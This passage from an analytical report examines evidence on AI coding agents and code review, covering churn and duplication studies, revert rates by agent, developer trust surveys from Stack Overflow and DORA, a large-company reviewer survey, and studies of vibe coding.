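People commented on two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review rose ninefold. Most of those got an automated review, since AI reviewers covered 84% of all pull requests by the end of the period. Average review time also rose by about 12% after a developer started using AI.

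Measured review time can rise because a team reviews less. Suppose five pull requests take one hour each to review and five take five hours each, for an average of three hours. If the team starts merging the easy ones without review, the average rises to five hours, although no individual review has become slower. Time to approval can be measured only for changes that somebody approved, so Chen and Stratton's 56.1% could partly reflect easy changes leaving the review queue, as they do at Meta. The increase in comments per change could have the same cause if those figures also exclude unreviewed changes.

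The samples and incentives differ too. Chen and Stratton estimate an average effect over hundreds of firms, which can combine firms that tightened review after an outage with others that relaxed it. Reviewers have a reason to approve quickly at a company that sets a target for merged pull requests, and a reason to take their time at one that requires senior approval for AI-written code. Researchers could probably settle much of this with Jellyfish's records, which cover both kinds of firm. They would need to publish the share of merged pull requests that no human approved, before and after each firm adopted agents.

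## Churn, duplication and reverts in code histories

If people approve code they haven't read, some of its flaws should surface after the merge, when someone has to fix, rewrite or remove the code. Version control records that work. Unlike an approval, this record can show that a change went wrong, though it rarely shows why.

### What the measures count

Churn is code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) counts a line as churned if someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. If a team adds 1,000 lines and rewrites 70 of them in that time, its churn is 7%. The team may have rewritten those lines because they were wrong, or because it released a rough version and improved it after watching customers use it. Churn also excludes bugs that nobody fixes within the two weeks.

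A moved line is one that a developer cuts from one place and pastes unchanged into another file or function. Developers often do this so that several features can share code written for one, so moved lines are a sign of reuse. Copy/pasted code duplicates lines instead of sharing them. If a developer copies a shop's postage calculation into both the checkout page and the invoice page, whoever later corrects the price for Norway has to remember to change both. Harding and Kloster count a copied line only if the copies enter the code in the same commit, so they miss the duplication when an agent in March rewrites a function that already existed in January. Other tools look for repeated blocks anywhere in the codebase.

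A revert undoes an earlier change. Researchers usually find reverts by searching commit messages, so they miss cases where a developer rewrites a bad function by hand without calling it a revert.

### GitClear's yearly reports

Harding and Kloster run GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes. Their 2024 report covered 153 million changed lines of code from GitClear's customers and popular open-source projects.

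| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Copy/pasted | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Churned | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The report's headline claim, that churn would double from its 2021 level, was based on a projected churn rate of 7.1% for 2024. Harding and Kloster got this figure by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to the earlier years.

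Later editions found similar trends. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million lines changed up to the end of 2024 and found that copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time that year. According to LeadDev, blocks of five or more duplicated lines became eight times as frequent during 2024.

The latest edition, which GitClear produced with the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose by 81% and moved code fell by 70%. Changes to code untouched for a year fell by 74%. Code that hides errors instead of fixing their cause became 47% more common, which matters for review because such code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Harding found it encouraging that duplication and churn were growing more slowly.

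GitClear has a commercial interest in these results because managers who worry about churn are likely to buy tools that measure it. The counts shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the evidence linking them to AI is weak. In its 2024 report, GitClear didn't identify which code AI had written. It assumed that Copilot use went from zero in 2021 to 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and found a correlation of 0.98 with churn. Almost anything that rose steadily over those years would have correlated about as well. The timing of the decline in moved code also fits an AI explanation poorly, since it fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2022, when Copilot was new, and by 3.6 in 2023, when many more people had it. The technology industry also went from rapid hiring to mass layoffs in this period, and a team that has lost many of its staff may well put off tidying its code.

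Shares can also mislead. Suppose a developer changes 1,000 lines a month, and 250 of those are moved lines. If AI helps her add another 1,000 new lines a month, the share of moved lines drops from 25% to 12.5%, even though she reorganizes as much code as before.

The latest edition identifies AI-assisted commits, which make up a quarter of the total, but the trends LeadDev reports compare one year with another. If AI-assisted commits caused the whole 81% rise in duplication, they would have to contain more than four times as much duplication as other commits. That is possible, especially if some AI use went undetected, but a direct comparison of the two kinds of commit would be much more convincing.

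### What GitClear found when it measured AI use

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), a GitClear study, makes a comparison of that kind for individual developers. It used records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025 by how much AI the developer had used. Regular users churned 87 lines a week, while non-users churned nine. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much, so their churn was a little over twice as high relative to their output. Their copy/pasted lines rose only in proportion to output, so the data don't support the idea that AI users duplicate more per unit of work.

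Harding acknowledges that regular AI users tend to be senior engineers, to work at startups, and to use AI most in weeks when they are coding intensively. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, the gap in output shrank from 4.2 times to 25%. Who the regular users are and when they use AI could also explain much of the gap in churn.

Harding also says churn is not always a sign of bad code, and his data give one reason to agree. Colleagues spent 3.1 times as long reviewing regular AI users' work, a smaller increase than the one in output. He suggests that these developers were polishing the AI's drafts before anyone else saw them. If so, some of the churn came from developers checking the code, and a developer who stopped reading her agent's code would have less churn.

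### Repositories that adopted Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 GitHub repositories that contained a configuration file for Cursor. They dated adoption from the first commit to such a file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these repositories with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file and used a difference-in-differences design to compare how the two groups changed.

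Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month after adoption, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29% and commits showed no clear change. The problems lasted longer than the gain in output. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security holes and poor structure, rose by 30%, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be chance.

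A project can gain warnings just by growing. If it goes from 10,000 lines with 100 warnings to 13,000 lines with 130, it has 30% more warnings at the same rate per line. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. So most of the damage came from having more code, and a smaller part from code that was harder to read. Both add to the review burden, because the next person to change the project has more to understand.

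He et al. argue that this debt then slows the project down. Their coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds the next month by about 39%, not the 64.5% stated in the paper. But complexity rose by 42%, and it would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor. The researchers therefore think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. Output stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the configuration file, which fits that explanation, though people also edit such files when they are busy on a project for other reasons.

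The configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. The study also has no data on who read the code. It covers Cursor up to August 2025, and later agents may write simpler code or much more code.

### Reverts, agent by agent

In September, Kraishan (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Not All Agents Are Equal*. He started from AIDev, the public collection of agent pull requests, and followed merged changes for 90 days. The full sample has 37,623 pull requests, 4,027 of them from people.

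| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Human | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Pooling the agents hides these differences, and the result depends on whether Codex is included. All five agents together have a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex the rate is 13.0%, which is above it.

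Codex's low rate may be largely due to how people use it. Its users may have discarded bad attempts before opening a pull request, and they had it write a lot of documentation, which rarely breaks anything. The human baseline is also an imperfect match. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but about 71% of the agent pull requests came from other repositories, where practices may differ.

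His revert count is somewhat noisy. He looked up later commits to the file each pull request changed most and flagged those whose messages mentioned a revert. As described, this would also catch reverts of someone else's changes to the same file, which might be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

Kraishan's churn figures need even more care, because he divides the number of later commits to a file by the size of the original change. Three later commits would give a score of 5.8 per hundred lines after a 52-line change, the human median, but 0.6 after a 495-line change, the median for Claude Code. The actual median scores were 5.3 for humans and 0.5 for Claude Code. Claude Code's code therefore looks more stable almost entirely because its pull requests are larger.

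Kraishan also searched the added code for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The rate for Claude Code was higher, at 9.5%, but its pull requests again added far more code, which gave more chances to find one. He concludes that the debt people feared from agents hasn't shown up on these measures. That is fair for popular projects and the agents of early 2025, within 90 days.

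### Whether a merge predicts good code

A revert requires someone to notice a problem. *Merged, Not Measured* instead re-ran 30 of agents' merged performance fixes to see whether they made the software faster. Eighteen produced the claimed improvement, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that its tests didn't cover.

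Only six of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could run delivered the claimed speedup. Reviewers may therefore have been merging the better fixes, but the rejected and merged groups aren't comparable, because the researchers chose rejected fixes that reported a measurement and chose merged fixes that changed a test. They also describe the work on rejected fixes as a pilot.

A reasonable review can still leave a fix's main claim unchecked. For example, Devin proposed a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested tightening the time limit in the new test from two seconds to one, another approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. The test would catch a return to six seconds, but nobody reported repeating the measurement. Only 11% of fixes came with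 a performance test or benchmark, so most gave reviewers less evidence than this one did.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) studied a similar question using 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube on each project just before and just after the merge and counted the new issues. *Merged, Not Measured* summarizes the result as showing that a merge is little indication of the quality of the code that follows. But the study covered only merged agent fixes, so it can't show whether rejected fixes or human ones would have been worse, and a SonarQube issue is much less serious than a bug that a customer runs into.

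### Bad code or unread code

The most informative study so far is *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 to find out why they were later changed. Xia and Miller used rules and a language model to sort each later commit by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or reformatting. A manual check of 100 commits agreed closely with the labels.

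Overall, developers changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people (an estimated 11% more often, with a 95% interval from 15% less to 45% more). But they made corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Churn is a blunt measure because it mixes bug fixes with new features and formatting, and the total looks almost the same for both kinds of author. Reverts alone would also have missed the difference. They were so rare that Xia and Miller's estimate ranges from 43% fewer to about three and a half times as many. That wide range and the dominance of Codex in Kraishan's data may explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

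Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written, so only part of this work fell to people. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person's commit the next month was a correction were about 9% higher. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found no significant change in bug reports per developer at companies, where more of the code may get a proper review.

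Xia and Miller provide the only direct evidence here that the extra fixing is due to the lack of review rather than to the agents, and it is weak. They found that for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests a project merged without review, its developers changed agents' lines about 6% faster relative to people's. The interval for this estimate barely excludes zero, and the six project characteristics they tested explain only 6% of the variation between projects. They also counted changes of every kind, not just bug fixes, so the projects that skip review may just be the ones that use agents on their newest and least settled features.

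A rough calculation suggests that missing review could explain part of the 49% but probably not all of it. In Agarwal's data, 25.4% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones received independent review. If agents and people wrote equally good code, and code without independent review needed fixing twice as often, agents' code would need about 15% more fixes. Even if reviewed code never needed fixing, the gap would be only 43%. The review shares count pull requests, not lines, and don't measure how closely anyone read the code. The true gap could also be far smaller than 49%.

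The record gives moderate support to the claim that agents' code in open-source projects has needed more bug fixes than people's code, but only slight evidence that review accounts for the difference. It doesn't establish the broader claims that AI code is worse or that unreviewed code is worse.

Researchers could extend Xia and Miller's analysis by linking each line in the data to the review of its own pull request, then comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes by agents and by people, within the same project and for the same kind of task. If agents' code needed more fixes even after careful review, the code itself would be a more likely cause than a lack of review. Projects choose which changes to review, though, so an experiment would be better. Meta is well placed to run one because its RADAR system already merges changes it classifies as safe, without human review. Meta could send a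 random half of those changes to a reviewer and count the later fixes in both halves, separately for agents and people, to measure how much review reduces them. The result would apply only to low-risk changes, since companies are unlikely to merge their riskiest code unreviewed for an experiment.

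## What developers say about trust, checking and workload

Version control records that a developer approved a change, but not whether they understood it or were too tired to read it properly. Researchers have to ask developers about that, and the results depend on how the questions are worded and who responds. The best-known finding, that developers are using AI more and trusting it less, is due in large part to a change in who responded.

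### Use and trust in the Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. For three years it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reports that 44% of developers said they did in 2023. The survey also asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work, with the same wording in 2024 and 2025.

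| Survey | Responses | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it | Who answered the trust question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 42% | n/a | People using AI or planning to |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 43% | 30% | Current users, judging by their number |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 79% | 33% | 46% | Nearly everyone, including non-users |

The 2023 trust figure comes from TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023). The later figures come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and its 2025 survey results (Stack Overflow, 2025). According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, so it predates most of the growth in coding agents.

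In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they used AI (61.8% of 60,907). In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, nearly all of the 33,662 who answered the question about AI use. The 2025 trust figure must therefore include thousands of people who don't use AI and presumably trust it less than users do.

If none of the non-users trusted AI in 2025, trust among users was 42% (32.7% divided by 78.5%), almost the same as in 2024. If non-users trusted it as much as users did, trust among users was 33%. Trust among users therefore probably fell by between one and ten percentage points. The rise in distrust is just as uncertain. If every non-user distrusted AI, 31% of users did, compared with 30% the year before.

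The same problem affects the figures on developers' general opinion of AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes enthusiasm as cooling, from 72% favourable in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025. Judging by the number of answers, the 2024 figure covers only people who used AI or planned to. If everyone who was favourable in 2025 also used AI or planned to, the comparable figure for that year is 71%. The company also suggests that a neutral option new in 2025 shifted some answers about trust, but its 2024 results already include a neutral option, which 26.6% chose.

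Sources give different figures for the share of developers who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025. The widely reported 29% seems to cover only the 29.6% who "somewhat" trusted it, without the 3.1% who highly trusted it. Stack Overflow's 2026 results page gives the 2025 figure as 31%.

In 2026 the company changed both questions. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the new question about use as "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" Respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used. The trust question no longer mentioned accuracy, and its new answers described when people would trust AI. Of the 14,304 people who replied, 48.0% trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16.3% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 6.6% for many tasks including important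 decisions. A further 12.3% didn't trust it for most work.

Stack Overflow (2026) adds up the first four groups and reports that more than 87% have some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who somewhat distrusts AI's accuracy can still trust output that she can easily verify. She could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing her mind. The share with a favourable view is a better guide, though the answer options for that question also changed slightly. It was 62% in 2026, a little higher than in 2025.

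### Why trust might fall while use rises

Some of the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 may still be real. For example, sceptics could have started using AI. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use it and 43% of them trust it. If 17 more start using it and only 20% of those newcomers trust it, trust among users falls to 38% without any developer trusting AI less than before.

This has some support, because lighter users do seem more sceptical. In a survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. But developers who trust AI may use it more often, so these figures don't show that sceptics joined later.

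Pressure from employers probably matters for some developers and could explain why a sceptic would start using AI, but use would have risen without it. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that the share of people using agents daily at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, and credits executives' support for shaping what companies adopt. Half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers and 28% of academic researchers. Among students, most of whom have no employer telling them to use AI, 38% used agents daily, almost the same share as developers. AI use among people learning to code also rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025.

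Developers may also have lost trust because they ran into more errors. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% said they had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Those are good reasons to be wary, but Stack Overflow didn't ask the same question in 2024, so the survey can't show whether errors had become more common or more annoying.

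The closest repeated question was about how well AI handled complex tasks. In 2024, 36% of respondents rated it good or very good. In 2025, 30% did, but 17% chose a new answer for people who didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know. Without them, the share was again 36%, while the share who rated AI bad or very poor rose from 43% to 48%. This is weak evidence of growing disappointment, and the change is far too small to explain a 15-point rise in distrust.

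The change in who answered is the best supported of these explanations, because the response counts show that it happened. Stack Overflow would have to survey the same people twice to find out whether individual developers lost trust.

### The opposite trend in Google's DORA survey

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that trust in AI rose along with its use. Between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of respondents using AI rose from 76% to 90%, while the share who trusted it "a little" or "not at all" fell from 39.2% to 30%, according to TechTarget (2025). The 2025 report appears to be DORA's latest annual report.

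Trust in AI rose by about nine points, from about 61% trusting it at least somewhat in 2024 to 70% in 2025. TechTarget's figures suggest a fall because it gives 87.9% for 2024, which apparently counts "a little" as trust. That figure can't use the same definition as the 39.2% who reported little or no trust that year, since the two add up to more than 100%.

DORA's answer scale helps explain why its 2025 figure is much higher than Stack Overflow's 33%. Respondents could choose from "not at all" to "a great deal", with no neutral option and no way to express active distrust. Somebody who neither trusts nor distrusts AI might well have chosen "somewhat". The scale doesn't explain why the two surveys' trends differ, but the presence of non-users in Stack Overflow's 2025 sample might.

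Low trust also doesn't necessarily mean that a developer thinks the code is wrong. DORA (2025) reports that people's reasons for mistrusting AI include loss of skills, loss of jobs and malicious use. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) describes a "trust and productivity paradox", in which 65% of respondents relied on AI at least moderately while some remained wary of it. Google Cloud (2025) reports that over 80% thought AI had made them more productive. Developers can reasonably rely on a tool that makes mistakes if they check its output, so the important question is how often they check it.

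### Distrusting code without always checking it

Sonar, which makes the SonarQube scanner used in He and colleagues' study of Cursor, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). The developers estimated that 42% of their code was AI-generated or AI-assisted. Although 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% said they always verified it.

At least 48% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code and sometimes left it unchecked, because 52% didn't always verify it and at most 4% trusted it fully. This doesn't mean that half of developers knowingly ship code they don't believe in, since the 48% can include people with slight doubts who only occasionally skip a check. A developer with such doubts who reads every line that handles payments, but runs a script to rename her own photos without reading it, would be in this group and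 is behaving sensibly.

In the earlier cost example, an $80 check was worth making because a defect would have cost $2,000. If the defect would cost only $100, the same check would prevent an expected loss of $6, so the developer should skip it even though she doesn't fully trust the code.

Sonar's figures fit reckless developers equally well. Someone who reads the photo script but skips the payment code would give the same two answers. We would need to know which code people leave unchecked and what they mean by verifying it, since some may count running the tests. Sonar also sells tools for checking code, so a gap between distrust and verification helps its sales. Comparing a strict standard of trust with a strict standard of checking makes that gap look as alarming as possible, though Sonar's interest in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong.

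The LeadDev survey from November had 377 respondents, of whom 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, and 38% said reviews had slowed down since their teams adopted AI, compared with 25% who said reviews had sped up.

In the same survey, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This is compatible with the 47% whose organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% reported both, so many organizations use AI review in addition to human review.

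But manual review can be fairly shallow. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Just 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Only 22% said their organization tracked defects that reached production, so few organizations would know if shallow review was causing harm.

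CodeRabbit stands to benefit from a finding that human reviewers can't cope. Its chief executive also told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The respondents included managers as well as engineers, and managers may know that their team has a review policy without knowing how closely the team follows it.

### Reviewers at one large company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, then surveyed a random sample of its active reviewers in July and August. They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. The survey produced 2,590 usable responses, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

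Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% of respondents have found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, while 22% have found it easier. The table shows some of the problems they reported.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
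| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Author's changes didn't address comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

Large changes were the most common problem and showed the clearest increase. Descriptions had improved, perhaps because AI writes them, but authors had become less able to explain their code. A reviewer may therefore have a good summary of a change but nobody who can answer questions about specific lines.

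Interviewees complained bitterly about authors who hadn't read their own code. One said that authors, when asked why their code worked a certain way, typically answered, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another described trying to coach an author's AI through review comments, which the author merely passed on to it. A third used to review trusted colleagues' work less rigorously but now checked every change as closely as an intern's, because a good record no longer showed that the author had been paying attention.

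The survey only partly supports these complaints. Respondents reported that code authors ignored their comments, repeated mistakes and disrespected their time less often than before. Newman and colleagues point out that they chose interviewees with heavy review loads, and that some worked on old code that AI handles badly. The interviews probably describe the busiest reviewers better than typical ones. Each survey comparison with the past also rests on only about 240 to 320 answers.

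AI review hadn't solved the problem of volume. None of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and the 82% of respondents who had used AI to help them review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16). Even so, most of those asked thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

Developers with more code to review have more reason to use AI review, so this result doesn't show that it wastes time. A developer with 30 pull requests to review each week may still be busier than one with three, even after AI saves her several hours. Newman and colleagues favour this explanation. The result does show that widespread AI review, at a company with plenty of access to it, hasn't been enough to make the workload manageable. Among users, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time,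 and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

About 71% of reviewers also said they now concentrated more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees thought this could make human review more valuable, because AI can deal with small errors first. But it also creates a new way for code to go unread. If an author hasn't read her agent's code and her colleague checks only the design, nobody has read details such as the condition that decides which parcels ship free, even though the pull request has had a thoughtful human review.

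When Newman and colleagues asked which strategies other than AI review had helped most, 27% of respondents put expecting authors to review their own changes before anyone else does in their top two. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came next, at 26%. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity, even though size was the most common complaint, but few respondents had seen this tried. Relative to the number who had seen each strategy tried, blocking large changes was almost as popular as self-review (about 61% compared with 66%). These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviewers caught more defects.

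### What reviewers ask of authors

Many reviewers have to judge work by strangers, unlike the developers at Newman's company, who share an employer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the October survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, examined how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. Respondents didn't reject changes just because AI wrote them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, an author who replied to questions, and someone who would maintain the code after the merge.

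Without these, reviewers were more likely to put the change off, send it to someone else, audit it or reject it. The researchers call the missing explanation and evidence, which the reviewer then has to supply, "reviewability debt". They distinguish this from incorrect code. Suppose an agent correctly fixes the postage to Norway. If the developer submitting the fix says which price list she used and how she tested the result, her colleague might need five minutes to review it. Otherwise, the colleague has to find the price list and work out the right answer, which could take half an hour.

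Respondents said they cared more about how newcomers took part in the current review than about the reputation on their profiles. Similarly, the interviewee no longer relied on colleagues' records. But the factors reviewers say they consider can differ from those that influence them. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, Microsoft engineers rated identical code lower when its listed author was junior.

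Many projects have rules that match what these reviewers want. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Most of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74% required some human involvement. Even when a rule requires authors to understand their code, a maintainer usually has to spend time asking them about it to find out whether they do.

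### How far to believe the answers

Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, and 9% gave usable responses. If struggling reviewers were more willing to answer, the results exaggerate the problem. For example, if half of the company's reviewers were struggling, and 12% of them replied compared with 6% of the others, the overall response rate would be 9%, but 67% of the replies would come from struggling reviewers. The results could also understate the problem, since the most overworked reviewers may have had no time for a survey.

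Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so it may miss developers who now get their answers from AI instead. A large sample doesn't correct for this. The number of responses fell by about two thirds between 2023 and 2026, to 30,903. Those who still respond may be more sceptical of AI than developers in general, and differences between years may reflect who has stopped responding.

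Estimates of time saved are particularly unreliable. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools got much better during that time, so the actual savings probably didn't fall that far. Developers may have counted savings differently, or different developers may have answered. Similar caution applies to Newman's survey, in which 68% said AI had made their reviews faster.

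Developers know better whether they felt rushed or tired than how many minutes they saved, so their answers about workload are more credible than their estimates of time saved. In Newman's survey, 56% found review more mentally draining than before and 24% disagreed. Repository data can't measure this strain, which is a burden on reviewers even if no extra defects get through.

Claims about careful checking are the most doubtful, because developers know they are supposed to check. These include the claims of the 48% in Sonar's survey who said they always verify AI code, and of LeadDev's 82%. Anonymous reviewers have much less reason to say falsely that their reviews are less thorough than they would like. The 35% who said this happened at least half the time may therefore be the most informative figure, though it could be too low, because reviewers who miss a defect usually don't know it.

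## Building software without reading the code

Some developers say openly that they don't read the code AI writes for them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described asking an AI for changes, often by voice, and accepting all of them without reading the diffs. He pasted error messages back in without comment. If the AI couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

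Karpathy was an experienced programmer who could have read the code. He also recommended the approach only mildly, calling it "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

### How the term widened

The post drew about 4.5 million views, and Collins English Dictionary made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025. By then many people were using it for any programming by instructing an AI. Michels and colleagues use Willison's narrower definition from March 2025, which excludes developers who have reviewed, tested and understood the code, even if an AI wrote every line. Karpathy replied to Willison that definitions would take time to settle.

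Software writers and developers still differ on what separates vibe coding from other programming with AI. In his short article *Vibe Coding* (2026), the veteran software writer Martin Fowler uses "agentic programming" for work in which an AI writes all the code but the developer reviews it and cares about its structure. Graham Dumpleton, who maintains several well-known Python tools, emphasizes expertise instead. In August 2026 he said that an AI assistant had written every line of his new testing library, but that this wasn't vibe coding because he knew exactly what the result had to be. A developer could meet that standard without reading every line.

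The narrow meaning of "vibe coding" is the useful one for studying unchecked acceptance. A study that uses the broad meaning includes people who read the code, so it can find that "vibe coders" check their work carefully.

### What people describe and what they do on camera

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources. They extracted 518 passages about why people vibe code, what happens when they do, and how they judge and check the results. The 132 passages about checking break down as follows:

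| Practice described | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Skipped testing or review | 36% |
| Tested or edited the code by hand | 29% |
| Trusted the output uncritically | 18% |
| Handed the checking back to the AI | 10% |
| Pasted errors back in instead of debugging | 5% |
| Ran the program to see whether it worked | 2% |
| Tried to check but got confused | 1% |

These percentages are shares of passages, not people. One article could supply several passages, and some passages come from writers commenting on what others do. The researchers also left out accounts by experienced developers who checked their code carefully throughout, so the 29% figure doesn't measure how common checking is. The paper mistakenly says that 29% of experienced developers adjust or test the code.

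The passages suggest that many vibe coders know they are giving up quality for speed. Speed accounted for 62% of the reasons people gave, and 68% of the passages about quality described the code as fast but flawed.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang et al., 2025) analysed seven recorded coding sessions, totalling about 16 hours and 254 prompts, along with 13 opinion videos. Five of the seven coders accepted every change the AI made. Two of those five did read code, but the other three never read any. Of those three, two had no professional programming background, and the third was a professional building a 3D game who admitted to not knowing enough about game engines.

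One coder worked for nearly five hours without opening a file. Over about an hour, this coder sent 31 prompts in a row containing only error messages, hoping Claude Code would eventually fix the problem. Chou and colleagues call repeating a request without adding information "rolling the dice". Such prompts made up nearly 40% of those sent by two of the coders who never read code, and typically under 20% for the rest. Coders who had looked at the code could say what they thought was wrong. One professional gave up on prompting, read the code and fixed the bug by hand.

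The coders were also performing for an audience, which may have affected how they worked. One announced for effect that he would accept everything "without even reading", although he did look at code elsewhere in the session. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) give the same warning about the data in their earlier study of vibe coding videos. Streamers may read less code than they would in private because reading is dull to watch, or they may explain more of what they do because viewers ask.

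### Professionals who read every change

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, who observed 13 experienced developers between August and October 2025 and found that nine carefully reviewed every change. The other four complicate the paper's claim that professionals don't vibe code. One used none of the agent's code. The other three were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation without necessarily reading its code, though they watched its decisions, tried out the program and, in two cases, refused to let it install software packages. The researchers reported that the nine who reviewed every change were all working in areas they knew well. As in the videos, people seem to read less when they are less able to judge the code, which is also when errors are easiest to miss.

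The developers also typically had the agent carry out only about two steps per prompt, so there was little to read at once. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and some developers were probably more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

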